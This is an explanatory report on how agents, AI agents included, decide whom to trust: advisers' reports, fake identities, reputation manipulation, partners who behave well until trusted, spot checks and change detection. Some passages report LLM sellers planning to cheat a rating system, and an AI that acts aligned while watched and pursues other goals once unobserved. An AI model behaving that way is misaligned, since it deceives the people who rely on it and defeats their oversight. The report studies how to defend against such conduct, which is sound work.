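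Psychologists have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People become less cynical when they also learn how those they chose not to trust would have behaved, but they rarely get this information.

It can instead reconsider some of the partners it has rejected. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), which describes a program that improves its own video-analysis software, gives a formula for the chance that the program permanently loses a good idea after one noisy trial:

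P(lost) = Φ((ω − Δ)/σ) × (1 − ρ).

Here Δ is the idea's true advantage over the current method, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and ω is a handicap that makes the idea look worse in its first trial than it really is. The program reconsiders a rejected idea with probability ρ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the advantage equals one standard deviation and there is no handicap, the program loses the idea 16% of the time when it never reconsiders and 8% when it reconsiders half of the rejected ideas. A handicap of half a standard deviation raises these figures to 31% and 15%. An honest partner that does badly on its first job because the work is unfamiliar would have a similar handicap.

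Denrell and March also found that the bias weakens when learners adapt more slowly, because a few early failures then have less influence. But they warned that slower learners are more likely to persist with an option that really is bad.

### Waiting before judging

*Optimism brings accurate perception in iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Görkem and Bingol, 2021) measures the effect of waiting in a simulated population of 100 agents. Half are cooperators and half are defectors, and each acts against its type 10% of the time. In this report's notation, honest partners have e = 0.1 and deceivers have d = 0.9. The simulation pairs agents at random until each pair has met about thirty times. If both agents agree to play, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

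Defectors always agree to play. A cooperator estimates the chance that its partner will cooperate using the formula of Mui and colleagues, which here is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2) after g good and b bad games. It refuses to play if the estimate is at or below a threshold. It asks other cooperators about partners it does not remember. The researchers varied the threshold, the number of partners a cooperator can remember, and the number of games (one, two or three) it must play with a partner before it may reject that partner.

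The largest reported difference came when cooperators could remember only 20 partners and the threshold was 0.5:

| | Judgement after one game | Judgement after three games |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' payoff relative to the population average | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Times a cooperator took another for a defector | about 35,000 | about 6,200 |
| Actual cooperators in memory | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Partners in memory judged to be cooperators | 0.7 | 0.05 |
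| Partners in memory not yet judged | 0 | 8.3 |

Each figure is an average over 30 simulations. Since the two groups are equally large, a relative payoff of 0.56 means cooperators earned about 39% as much as defectors. With the longer wait, they earned about 31% more than defectors.

Forgetting made the early mistakes worse. When a cooperator's memory was full, it made room by forgetting a partner it believed to be a cooperator. It therefore forgot honest partners it had judged correctly and remembered those it had misjudged, who could not change its judgment. When it waited longer before judging, most of the honest partners in its memory were still unjudged, so it kept playing with them.

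A hand calculation that leaves out forgetting and other agents' reports shows how much waiting helps by itself. If the truster judges from the first game, it rejects the 10% of honest partners whose first game is bad. It also rejects the 9% who have a good game and then a bad one, because an estimate of exactly 0.5 counts as a rejection. An honest partner with two good games survives a bad third one, so the truster has rejected 19% by the end of the third game. If it judges only after three games, it rejects partners with two or three bad results, which happens to 2.8% of honest partners (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

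| | Judged from the first game | Judged only after three games |
|---|---|---|
| Honest partners rejected by the third game | 19% | 2.8% |
| Average number of the first three games played with a defector | 1.11 | 3 |
| Defectors still accepted after the third game | 1% | 2.8% |

Waiting thus saves about one honest partner in six, at the price of almost two more games with each defector.

The simulations support this explanation. When agents never acted against their type and cooperators could remember at least 60 partners, waiting brought no benefit because the first game revealed a partner's type. When agents acted against their type 10% of the time, waiting helped even with ample memory.

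Cooperators could also give second chances by lowering the threshold. A partner that fails its first game has an estimate of 1/3, so it gets another game at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. When cooperators judged from the first game, a threshold of 0.3 gave the best results overall. But Görkem and Bingol found that cooperators needed a stricter threshold when they waited longer to judge, because a long wait and a low threshold together were too lenient. After three games, a threshold of 0.3 rejects only partners that failed all three, so 27% of defectors pass, compared with 2.8% at a threshold of 0.5.

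### What the simulation leaves out

The rise from 0.56 to 1.13 is probably larger than most trusters could expect, because it comes from a setting where quick judgement did unusually badly. Cinar and Bingol (2019), in *Getting recommendation is not always better*, found a dip at the same memory size in an earlier version of the model, where agents always judged after one game. An agent that keeps a complete record of its partners would avoid the forgetting that deepened the dip.

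In this game, a cooperator loses no points by trusting a defector. The victim of a defection gets zero points, the same as from a refused game. With the 10% noise, a cooperator gains an average of 0.41 points from a game with a defector, compared with 2.89 from a game with another cooperator. It would therefore maximise its own payoff by never refusing anyone. Refusing a defector helps a cooperator only relative to the rest of the population, because it denies the defector an average of 4.41 points.

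Now suppose that a truster gains one unit from each game with an honest partner and loses x units in each game with a defector. Half of its partners are defectors, it meets each partner thirty times, and it forgets nothing. Waiting for three games gives it about 4.2 more games with each honest partner and 1.9 more with each defector, so it should wait only if x is below about 2.2. If it meets each partner only ten times, waiting adds just 1.3 games with each honest partner, and the limit falls to about 0.7. A truster that risks far more on each interaction than it can gain should not use the three-game rule unless it can limit the waiting period to small jobs.

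The simulated cooperators also cannot choose whom they meet, so the experiment tests when to reject a partner, not how to find the best one. The defectors defect at the same rate from the first game, but one that cooperated for the first three would pass every time.

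## Using other agents' reports to shorten the wait

A truster can also ask an agent that has already dealt with the partner. Suppose this adviser reports four interactions without a problem. If the report is true and the partner did similar work for the adviser, the truster learns as much as it would from four interactions of its own, and may only need to send a message. The truster learns less if the adviser might be lying.

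Suppose that a fraction w of advisers praise every partner and that the rest truthfully report the results of n interactions. In the running example, an honest partner always gets a favourable report, and a deceiver gets one with probability

P(favourable report | deceiver) = w + (1 − w)(1 − d)ⁿ.

With w = 0.2 and n = 4, the share of deceivers let through is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.25. Two clean interactions would let through the same share, so the report of four is worth only two.

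| Advisers that lie (w) | Worth of a report of 4 clean interactions | Most that any favourable report can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 interactions | no limit |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The values in the last column have a limit because a liar can claim any number of clean interactions. If a fifth of advisers lie, a report of a thousand clean interactions is worth only 2.3 clean interactions.

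Some liars also denounce honest partners. If all liars do this, the same favourable report is worth 1.7 interactions, and an unfavourable report no longer proves that the partner is a deceiver. A denounced partner then has a 48% chance of being one, so a truster that rejected every denounced partner would be wrong about half the time.

### When a question is cheaper than an interaction

In the running example, a truster that observes directly and stops at the first lie expects to lose 4.83 units. If it first gets a report worth two interactions, it needs at most two interactions of its own and expects to lose 2.93 units plus the price of the question. It should therefore ask whenever the question costs less than 1.9 units.

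As a rough rule, asking is cheaper if a question costs less than the interactions it replaces. A truster that is about to trust its partner has no interactions left to replace, so it should compare the price with the loss that the answer could prevent:

P × L × (1 − w) × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ],

where P is the current chance that the partner is a deceiver. After four clean interactions, P is about 1.5% and this value is 1.15 units. Another interaction would save only 0.77 units and cost 1, so a cheap question can be worth asking even when further testing is not.

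### Asking enough agents to outvote the liars

A truster that cannot tell which advisers lie can use the majority-vote rule of Sen and Sajja. If l of N agents are liars, the truster asks q agents at random, choosing the smallest q for which truthful agents form a majority with probability at least g:

Σ C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i) / C(N, q) ≥ g, summed over i from ⌊q/2⌋ + 1 to q.

Each term is the chance that exactly i of the q agents are truthful. For N = 40, l = 4 and g = 0.95, one agent is not enough, because the chance of picking a truthful one is only 90%. Of the 9,880 possible groups of three, 7,140 have three truthful agents and another 2,520 have two. That gives a truthful majority in 97.8% of groups, so q = 3. With 10 liars, seven agents give 94.8%, just short of the 95% target, so the truster has to ask nine.

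If honest partners never err and d = 0.5, the truster could reach a 5% error level with five interactions of its own. Dividing five by q gives the highest price at which asking is still cheaper:

| Liars among 40 agents | Agents to ask (q) | Highest worthwhile price of a question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.67 interactions |
| 8 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.20 |
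| 18 | 35 | 0.14 |

The comparison slightly favours asking because it leaves out the risk that a lying majority will make the truster reject an honest partner, which never happens with direct testing here. Asking is more attractive when deception is rare. At d = 0.1 the truster needs 29 interactions of its own, so asking can be worthwhile even with 16 liars and even if a question takes slightly more resources than an interaction. When deception is this rare, however, the advisers must have watched the partner long enough to know whether it is honest.

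Sen and Sajja tested the rule in simulations with 40 users and 100 tasks. Good service providers performed at 0.8 on average and poor ones at 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Twenty users also saw a slightly inaccurate version of each result. Users kept a running estimate of each provider's performance, starting at 0.5, and called a provider good if the estimate was above 0.5. The user with a task then chose at random among the providers that most of its advisers called good.

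With g = 0.95, average performance stayed steady as the number of liars rose from 4 to about 16. With more liars than that, it fell. Performance was also worse when good and poor providers were more alike, when their results varied more, and when fewer users saw each result.

It also fell when users underestimated the number of liars. Sen and Sajja tried estimates of 80% and 50% of the true number, and the lower one did more harm. With an underestimate, the formula has the truster ask too few agents. If it assumes 8 liars when there are 16, it asks 5 agents instead of 25, and its chance of a truthful majority is 69% instead of 95%.

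### Why performance fell at 16 liars

Sen and Sajja say the fall occurs because the number of agents to ask exceeds the population at about 16 liars. Their formula does not support this, since it requires asking 25 of the 40 agents when 16 are liars. Asking 33 (2l + 1, where l is the number of liars) would guarantee a truthful majority. The rule fails only at 20 liars, when half the population lies and no number of agents is enough.

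The program may have calculated q as if the truster could ask the same agent more than once. The truster would then need fewer than 30 answers with 14 liars but about 65 with 16, which is more than the population and would match the explanation.

Another possible cause is that truthful users are sometimes mistaken. The formula guarantees only that the majority is truthful, and when there are 13 truthful agents and 12 liars, a single mistake can reverse the result. If each user's belief is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is right in about 92% of cases with 4 or 10 liars, 85% with 16 and 76% with 18. Such mistakes would also keep performance fairly steady before it falls, and they fit the finding that performance was worse when fewer users saw each result. Sen and Sajja did not publish the values of q that their program used, so either cause is possible.

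### Giving each adviser its own weight

A truster learns which advisers were right once it deals with the partner directly. If liars always lied, as they do in Sen and Sajja's model, the truster could identify all of them by asking about one partner it already knew. Liars that sometimes tell the truth are harder to identify, so many trust models keep a score for each adviser.

In *Trust beyond reputation*, Liu, Datta and Rzadca (2011) scored advisers with the formula that Mui and colleagues used for partners, but counted correct predictions instead of good encounters. They weighted each adviser's opinion in proportion to the adviser's score. An adviser with eight correct predictions out of eight scores 0.9, and one with two out of four scores 0.5. This weighting is too generous for yes-or-no questions, because an adviser that is right half the time does no better than a coin flip but still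 gets a weight of 0.5. If advisers err independently, the best weight is ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the adviser's accuracy. This weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below that, because when an adviser is usually wrong, the opposite answer is usually right.

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* instead gives the evidence in a report less weight. It uses Wang and Singh's measure of certainty to convert the reported results into a degree of belief, then multiplies that by the truster's belief in the adviser. For example, four clean interactions have a certainty of 0.54. If the truster's belief in the adviser is 0.5, the product is 0.27, which is about the certainty of 1.1 clean interactions. With the same belief in the adviser, a report of one clean interaction counts as 0.4 of an interaction. The truster can add these reduced counts to its own results if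 the reports are independent.

The same method penalises advisers according to how sure they claimed to be. Suppose one adviser reports a single bad interaction with a partner, another reports a hundred bad interactions, and the partner turns out to be good. The first report has a certainty of 0.25 and the second has a certainty of 0.99, so the second adviser loses about four times as much credit.

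In *An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation*, Hang, Wang and Singh tested a similar method with half the advisers reporting the opposite of the truth. The partner behaved well half the time, and the truster's final estimate was 0.52. This is weak evidence that the method can filter out liars, because the opposite of one half is also one half, so a plain average of all the reports would have been about as accurate.

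An adviser can also exploit its score. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents accuse one another of misconduct. Each accuser starts with a reputation of 2/3, and the system investigates when the reputations of the agents making an accusation add up to at least 2/3. An agent that makes one true accusation for every two false ones keeps a reputation of at least 1/3, so two such agents can always trigger an investigation. The remedy is to count false accusations more heavily than true ones. If each false one counted five times, the same agent's reputation would fall towards 1/11.

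### When direct experience should take over

In Yu and Singh's *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (2002), the truster relies on advisers only if it has never dealt with the partner, so it ignores useful reports after its first interaction. In the running example, the chance that the partner is a deceiver is 11% after one clean interaction, but a report worth two more clean interactions would lower it to 3%.

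ReGreT, a trust model by Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, makes the change gradually. It sets an "intimate" number of interactions, itm, after which more experience no longer makes the truster's own opinion more reliable. Before that, the reliability of n interactions is

reliability = sin(πn / 2·itm),

where π is the usual 3.14, not the share of deceivers. With itm = 10, one interaction gives a reliability of 0.16, four give 0.59 and ten give 1.

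In a fuller account of ReGreT, Sabater lowers this figure if the partner's results vary, and uses it to divide the weight between direct experience and reputation:

trust = reliability × direct trust + (1 − reliability) × reputation.

Trust scores range from −1 to 1. A partner with four perfect results and a reputation of −0.5 gets a trust score of 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × (−0.5) = 0.38. After ten perfect results, its reputation no longer affects the score.

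Sabater notes that there is nothing special about the sine curve and that itm depends on the application. Setting itm too low can be dangerous. If deceivers deceive in a tenth of their interactions, 35% of them get through ten interactions without deceiving, and a truster with itm = 10 would then ignore every warning about them. A safer choice for itm is the number of interactions the truster would need without advisers, which is 29 for this deception rate and a 5% error level.

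### What a partner's group reveals

A truster that finds no adviser may still know something about similar partners. ReGreT lets a stranger inherit the reputation of its group, such as the company it belongs to. Liu and colleagues developed this idea in StereoTrust, where the truster forms its own groups from any features it can observe. The truster adds up its good and bad results with all members of a group and calculates the expected success rate as it would for a single partner. If the stranger belongs to several groups, each group's rate is weighted by the number of interactions the truster has had with its members.

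For example, if the truster has had 18 good and 2 bad results with one of the stranger's groups, and 2 good and 3 bad with another, the expected success rates are 19/22 = 0.86 and 3/7 = 0.43. The first group accounts for 20 of the 25 interactions, so its weight is 0.8, and the stranger's initial expected success rate is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.78.

In a calculation where partners are either honest or deceivers, evidence about a partner's group changes π, the share of deceivers assumed at the start. A lower π can shorten the wait by several interactions, but group evidence cannot distinguish a deceiver from honest members of the same group.

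Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated reviewers, 40% of them dishonest. They measured the average gap between predicted and true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Evidence used | Error for honest reviewers | Error for dishonest reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups only | 0.131 | 0.259 |
| Average of other agents' reports | 0.145 | 0.164 |
| Groups and some reports | 0.105 | 0.097 |

Within each group, the combined method divides the members the truster knows into honest and dishonest ones, then uses reports to judge which the stranger resembles. It also did better than using groups alone on real data from the review site Epinions, with an error of 0.051 compared with 0.101. More than 91% of ratings there were positive, so trusters had little experience of bad reviewers to learn from.

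The simulation was designed so that honest and dishonest reviewers mostly wrote about different kinds of product, which made groups informative. A deceiver that can choose its group will join one with a good record, so the truster should group agents by features that are hard to fake.

### Many reports from one source

Combining reports works only if they are independent. Yu and Singh combine beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9 from two advisers into a belief of 0.98, since 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98. If the second adviser is repeating the first, the truster has only one piece of evidence and no reason to go above 0.9.

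Colluding liars cause the same problem. Suppose again that a fifth of advisers lie and two advisers each report four clean interactions. If they lie independently, the reports together are worth four interactions and leave a 1.5% chance that the partner is a deceiver. If they collude, so that either both lie or neither does, the reports are worth 2.3 interactions and the chance is 4.8%. The second report then adds only 0.3 of an interaction, and ten more would add almost nothing.

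Sabater divides possible advisers into clusters that deal with one another often, and asks only the best-connected agents in each cluster. In one example, three questions cover ten agents. This also avoids asking several agents that would give much the same answer. Sabater gives little credibility to an adviser that cooperates closely with the partner. Both methods require the truster to know who deals with whom, which colluding agents will try to hide.

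### New identities

An agent that can easily create identities can use them to pose as advisers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent with many identities could endorse itself so often that nobody notices a real customer's warning. Sen and Sajja's rule doesn't protect against this, because the deceiver can create as many lying advisers as it wants.

Manipulating an agent's reputation is already cheap under ERC-8004, a standard for public registries in which AI agents have identities and receive ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

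| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

According to *AgentValve* (2026), the analysis flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. Some genuine reviewers may share a source, so the true percentages could be lower. But *AgentValve* also reports that one top rating can lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90, so a deceiver needs very few reviewers.

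A deceiver can also escape its record by taking a new identity. Suppose there are 800 honest agents and 200 deceivers, and each deceiver appears under five identities in turn. Newcomers then include 800 honest agents and 1,000 deceiver identities, which raises π for a newcomer from 20% to 56%. With d = 0.5, the truster needs seven clean interactions instead of four to reach 1.5%, so honest newcomers wait longer to be trusted.

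If identities are verifiable, sharing experience can limit the damage even when most agents are dishonest and work together. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a method for deciding which pairs of agents should interact. Honest agents using it lose at most an amount proportional to k^(2/3) for each dishonest agent, compared with dealing only with one another, where k is the average number of interactions per agent. A thousand times as many interactions raises this limit only a hundredfold. The honest agents share the loss, so each one does not have to be deceived by the same agent to learn that it is dishonest.

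Christiano also proves that no method can keep the loss per dishonest agent below an amount proportional to k^(1/2), because honest agents need that much experience to identify the dishonest ones. Since these limits apply to each identity, a deceiver that can freely create new identities can do unlimited damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every agent to an identifiable person or company, which would let a truster count all of a deceiver's identities as one.

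## Partners who behave well until they are trusted

The fixed-rate formula for the optimal number of interactions assumes that a deceiver deceives as often during the test as afterwards. A deceiver that knows how many clean interactions the truster requires can supply exactly that number and start deceiving once it is trusted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "last-mile betrayal" and lists it among the risks of letting agents from different organisations deal with each other.

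Bayes' rule cannot help against a partner that behaves well only until it is trusted. A result changes the truster's belief only if it is more likely from one type of partner than from the other, and a strategic deceiver makes its early results exactly as good as an honest partner's. If honest partners err in a tenth of their interactions, the deceiver can err equally often. If all the deceivers in the running example behave this way, the chance that a partner is a deceiver stays at 20% after four clean interactions or four hundred, so waiting longer delays the betrayal without making it less likely.

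If only some deceivers are strategic, watching can still catch the others. Suppose 5% of partners are strategic deceivers, 15% deceive half the time from the start, and 80% are honest. After four clean interactions, a truster who assumes that all deceivers deceive half the time from the start will put the chance that the partner is a deceiver at 1.5%. The actual chance is 6.9%, and no amount of further watching will bring it below 5.9%. The best number of interactions falls from four to three, because watching can catch fewer of the deceivers.

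*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes several tricks that Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen identified among sellers in online markets. In one, called value imbalance, a seller earns its reputation on small sales and uses it to cheat on large ones. In another, a seller cheats just before leaving the market, when it no longer needs its reputation. *ReputationPro* (2013) mentions a Californian who took more than $300,000 from victims in such a case.

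Language models also come up with these tricks. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, play buyers and sellers in a simulated market where ratings were the only protection. Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but when the researchers questioned them before they acted, all of them said they planned to exploit the end of the game, and 23% said they planned to use value imbalance. These are stated intentions, which the questions may have encouraged, so they do not show how many sellers would have followed through.

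### Checking less after trust

Han and colleagues' model of players that check less once they trust, mentioned at the start, includes a deceiver designed to exploit the reduced checking. Pairs of players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasts 50 rounds on average. In each round, both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Finding out what the partner did reduces a player's payoff by ε, which is 0.25 unless stated otherwise.

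There are five strategies:

| Strategy | What it does | When it pays to check |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Never |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Trusting cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until it trusts, then cooperates unless a check reveals a defection | Every round until it trusts, then with probability p |
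| Late defector | Cooperates until it is trusted, then always defects | Every round until it is trusted |

Trust begins when the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold, θ, normally 3. After that, the trusting cooperator checks the partner's moves only occasionally, normally with probability p = 0.25. If a check reveals a defection, the trusting cooperator goes back to tit-for-tat. The late defector uses the same θ, so it knows exactly when to start defecting. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for the trusting cooperator, since a real deceiver might have to spend resources to find out the threshold.

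When a trusting cooperator meets a late defector, they cooperate for θ rounds. The betrayal then lasts until the first spot check. In a game of r rounds, its average length is

K = [1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] / p,

which is almost exactly 1/p in a long game, or four rounds at p = 0.25. For the remaining rounds, both players defect and the truster goes on paying to check. With the payoffs above, the totals are

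truster: θ(1 − ε) − K − ε(r − θ − K)

late defector: θ(1 − ε) + 2K.

With the usual values, the truster's total is 2.25 − 4 − 10.75 = −12.5, and the late defector's is 2.25 + 8 = 10.25. The truster loses 4 units to the betrayal and 10.75 to checking its partner 43 times after it already knows the partner is a defector. If it could walk away after the betrayal, its total would be −1.75.

The same formulas give the effect of a longer trial:

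| Threshold (θ) | Average rounds of betrayal | Truster's total | Late defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | −12.5 | 10.25 |
| 5 | 4 | −10.5 | 11.75 |
| 10 | 4 | −5.5 | 15.5 |

The truster loses the same amount from the betrayal at every threshold. A longer trial improves its total only because it gains from the deceiver's cooperation before the betrayal. In the running example, the truster loses one unit per interaction and earns nothing, so a longer trial would only lower its total.

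### Which strategies spread

Han and colleagues let the five strategies compete in a population of 100 players, who tended to copy others with higher payoffs and occasionally switched strategies at random. They measured a strategy's success by the share of time the whole population used it.

Trusting cooperators were the most common when the cost of a check was between 0 and about 0.3. Tit-for-tat also did well at zero cost, but it declined quickly as the cost rose because it checks in every round. When the cost was high, players who always defect became the most common.

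An intermediate rate of spot checks worked best unless checks were free. A truster that checks too often loses the savings from trusting, and one that checks too rarely is exploited for a long time. With very rare checks, late defectors, which cooperate until they are trusted, were the most common strategy at intermediate checking costs. When checks were rare and their cost was low, the population cooperated less than it did without trust-based strategies, because tit-for-tat alone would have been more careful.

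The researchers also multiplied all the payoffs to represent higher stakes, leaving the amount deducted for each check unchanged. In games of about 20 rounds, trusting cooperators did best at medium stakes. At a thousand times the normal payoffs, they almost disappeared and late defectors dominated, because 20 rounds are too few to make up for the loss from a betrayal. In longer games, trusting cooperators remained the most common strategy even at high stakes.

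Han and colleagues repeated the simulations with thresholds of 5 and 10 and report the same patterns. This fits the table above, in which the length of the betrayal depends on p, not θ.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to milder games and to players that sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Reducing p from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the milder games but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is most tempting. With p = 0.04, a betrayal in a 50-round game lasts about 21 rounds. The paper also compares the late defector to an AI system that behaves as its developers want during training and pursues other goals once they stop watching closely.

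Neither model lets θ or p evolve, so the simulations do not show which values a population would settle on.

### How often to check

A single truster can calculate its best rate of spot checks if it knows roughly how many deceivers there are. Suppose it has M interactions left after it decides to trust, a check costs ε, each betrayal costs B, and it leaves as soon as it finds one. Checks on honest partners cost (1 − π)Mεp on average, and betrayals cost about πB/p. The sum is lowest at

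p* = √[πB / ((1 − π)Mε)].

For M = 47, ε = 0.25, B = 1 and π = 0.2, this gives p* = 0.15.

| Chance of a check (p) | Cost of checking honest partners | Cost of betrayals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The rate of checking should rise with the square root of the damage, so a truster that can lose a hundred times as much should check ten times as often, up to every interaction. Han and colleagues kept the checking probability p at 0.25 as they raised the stakes, which partly explains why their trusting cooperators did so badly in important games. More frequent checks would not have prevented every loss, because a check reveals a betrayal only after it has happened, so a deceiver can betray the truster once even at p = 1.

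Spot checks can also make betrayal unprofitable. A partner that cooperated with the trusting cooperator for all 50 rounds would earn 50 units, far more than the late defector's 10.25. A selfish partner that understood the game would therefore keep cooperating, unless it knew when the relationship would end. In that case, at p = 0.25, its best plan is to cooperate until three rounds remain and then defect, which earns it an average of 4.6 units in those rounds instead of 3. Players in Han and colleagues' model cannot plan for the end because it comes at random. Real sellers often can, and Lei and colleagues cite a finding that negative feedback about eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave.

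### Raising the stakes slowly

The first betrayal always succeeds, so the truster can try to make it happen while little is at stake. Economists have studied this approach since Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), which modelled an agent deciding whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. The other agent becomes credible by being reliable, and Sobel worked out when that agent gains by exploiting its credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that trust-building usually comes before exploitation in later models too.

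In one of Sobel's models, the amount at stake each time is random, which can give a deceiver a reason to behave well until a valuable job comes along. Suppose that jobs are worth anything from 0 to 100 units with equal probability, that a deceiver can steal the value of one job, and that it values a unit from the next job at 0.9 of a unit today. If honest work earns it nothing, it should do every job worth less than about 63 units honestly and steal the first one worth more, which gives it 81 units on average. If every job were worth 50 units, it would steal 50 immediately because it would have no reason to wait.

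If the truster controls the stakes, it can make waiting unattractive. Suppose it entrusts its partner with 100 units, and the partner can either keep them or do the job honestly for a fee of 5%. The deceiver again values the next job at 0.9. Stealing now brings 100. Waiting for one more job brings a fee of 5 now plus 0.9 times the next stake:

- If the next stake is also 100, waiting is worth 5 + 90 = 95, so the deceiver steals now.
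- If it is 105, waiting is worth 99.5, and the deceiver still steals now.
- If it is 110, waiting is worth 104, and the deceiver stays honest for another job.
- If it is 200, waiting is worth 185.

The deceiver is indifferent when the next stake is 95/0.9, or about 105.6. In general, for a fee f and a discount factor v, the stakes must grow by a factor of less than

(1 − f)/v

per job. This is a rearranged version of a condition in Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*. In their model, a principal sets the size of each project and an agent decides whether to cooperate or betray.

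Suppose the truster starts at 10 units and eventually wants to entrust its partner with 1,000:

| Growth per job | Increases needed to reach 1,000 | When the deceiver steals | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | On the first job | 10 |
| 10% | 49 | Just before the top | 970 |
| 100% | 7 | At the top | 1,000 |

Raising the stakes of a trial by 10% per job protects the truster little better than doubling them each time, because a deceiver will behave well for more jobs before cheating.

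How fast the stakes can safely grow depends on how patient the deceiver is. If it values the next job at 0.94 instead of 0.9, the stakes can grow by only about 1% per job, and reaching 1,000 takes about 435 increases. If it values the next job at more than 0.95, the fees from honest work are worth more than the stake, and it never steals if the stake stays constant. Deceivers that are almost patient enough to stay honest are therefore the hardest to expose.

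### Keeping to the schedule

A slow schedule also tempts the truster to abandon it early. With 5% growth, every deceiver of the kind in the example steals on the first job, so a partner that does that job properly must be honest. The truster would then like to jump straight to 1,000 units instead of working through all 95 increases. But if deceivers expect this, they will do the first job honestly and steal the 1,000 units, so the schedule works only if they believe the truster will keep to it.

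In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) examined partners who can revise their plans as they learn about each other. Watson found that under a strong condition on these revisions, only one pattern is possible, and it starts with small stakes. Watson (2002) studied the most efficient arrangements without that condition. The stakes also grow over time in these arrangements, but honest and dishonest partners separate quickly. Honest partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

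Hua and Watson model many kinds of deceiver, some more tempted to betray than others, and let the principal change its plan at any point. In the outcomes that remain possible, the most tempted deceivers betray first, while the stakes are lowest. The stakes rise gradually as the less tempted ones drop out, and reach their maximum only after the last deceiver has gone. Until then, the principal never gains by skipping ahead to higher stakes, because some deceivers are still left to expose.

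Starting small also means earning less from honest partners, which Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, measured in an experiment. A sender could offer no trust, or low, medium or high trust, and the receiver could honour it or default. In the basic version, the sender got 24 units if it offered no trust. High trust brought 56 if honoured and nothing otherwise, while low trust brought 32 if honoured and 20 otherwise. Testing a receiver with low trust therefore risked only 4 units, but with an honest receiver it earned 24 units less per round than high trust would have. In a second version, the sender could choose only between high trust and none.

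Kartal and colleagues compared four pairs of games. The intermediate levels increased the players' joint payoff in only one pair, in which some receivers always defaulted and the sender gained relatively little from trust. In the other pairs, they made no difference or reduced the joint payoff, because most senders were willing to offer high trust immediately and the small steps only delayed the gains. *Building trust* suggests that the very small first loans of microcredit lenders may be too cautious for the same reason.

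This is consistent with *One Step at a Time* (2020), which compares the same kinds of schedule in a coordination game. It proves that whenever players who start at high stakes succeed, players who build up to those stakes gradually also succeed once they get there. That result is about whether cooperation survives, whereas Kartal and colleagues also counted what the players earned along the way. When deceivers are rare or do little damage, a truster can lose more by starting small than it saves.

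A small first job can also test competence. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, studied trial orders that buyers place with firms in developing countries to find out whether the firms can handle a large project. Such a test may expose an incompetent partner, but a strategic deceiver has no reason to fail it.

### Noticing a change in conduct

The trusting cooperator treats any defection it finds as a betrayal, which is too strict when honest partners make mistakes. If they err in 5% of interactions and the truster checks a quarter of them, it has a 45% chance of catching an honest partner's error within 47 rounds. But Perret and colleagues point out that the trusting cooperator overlooks accidents in the rounds it does not check, whereas tit-for-tat retaliates against every one. In their prisoner's dilemma, trust-based strategies increased cooperation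 most when players made accidental moves 2% to 3% of the time.

A truster that instead judges the whole record may react far too slowly, because a deceiver can build a good record first to protect itself. In Wald's running total, S, with e = 0.1 and d = 0.5, a bad result adds 1.61 and a good one subtracts 0.59. If the truster keeps adding for 100 interactions with a partner that acts honestly, S falls to about −37. When the partner then starts deceiving half the time, S rises by only 0.51 per interaction on average, so it takes about 78 more interactions to reach the rejection threshold of 2.94.

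The remedy is to stop S from falling below zero:

new S = max(0, old S + change).

Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test. A partner can no longer build up credit by behaving honestly, so the truster always needs the same amount of new evidence to become suspicious. With the threshold still at 2.94, the test detects the change after 5.4 checked interactions on average, but it also raises a false alarm about once in every 93 checked interactions with an honest partner. Raising the threshold by 2.3 makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer and delays detection by four or five checks.

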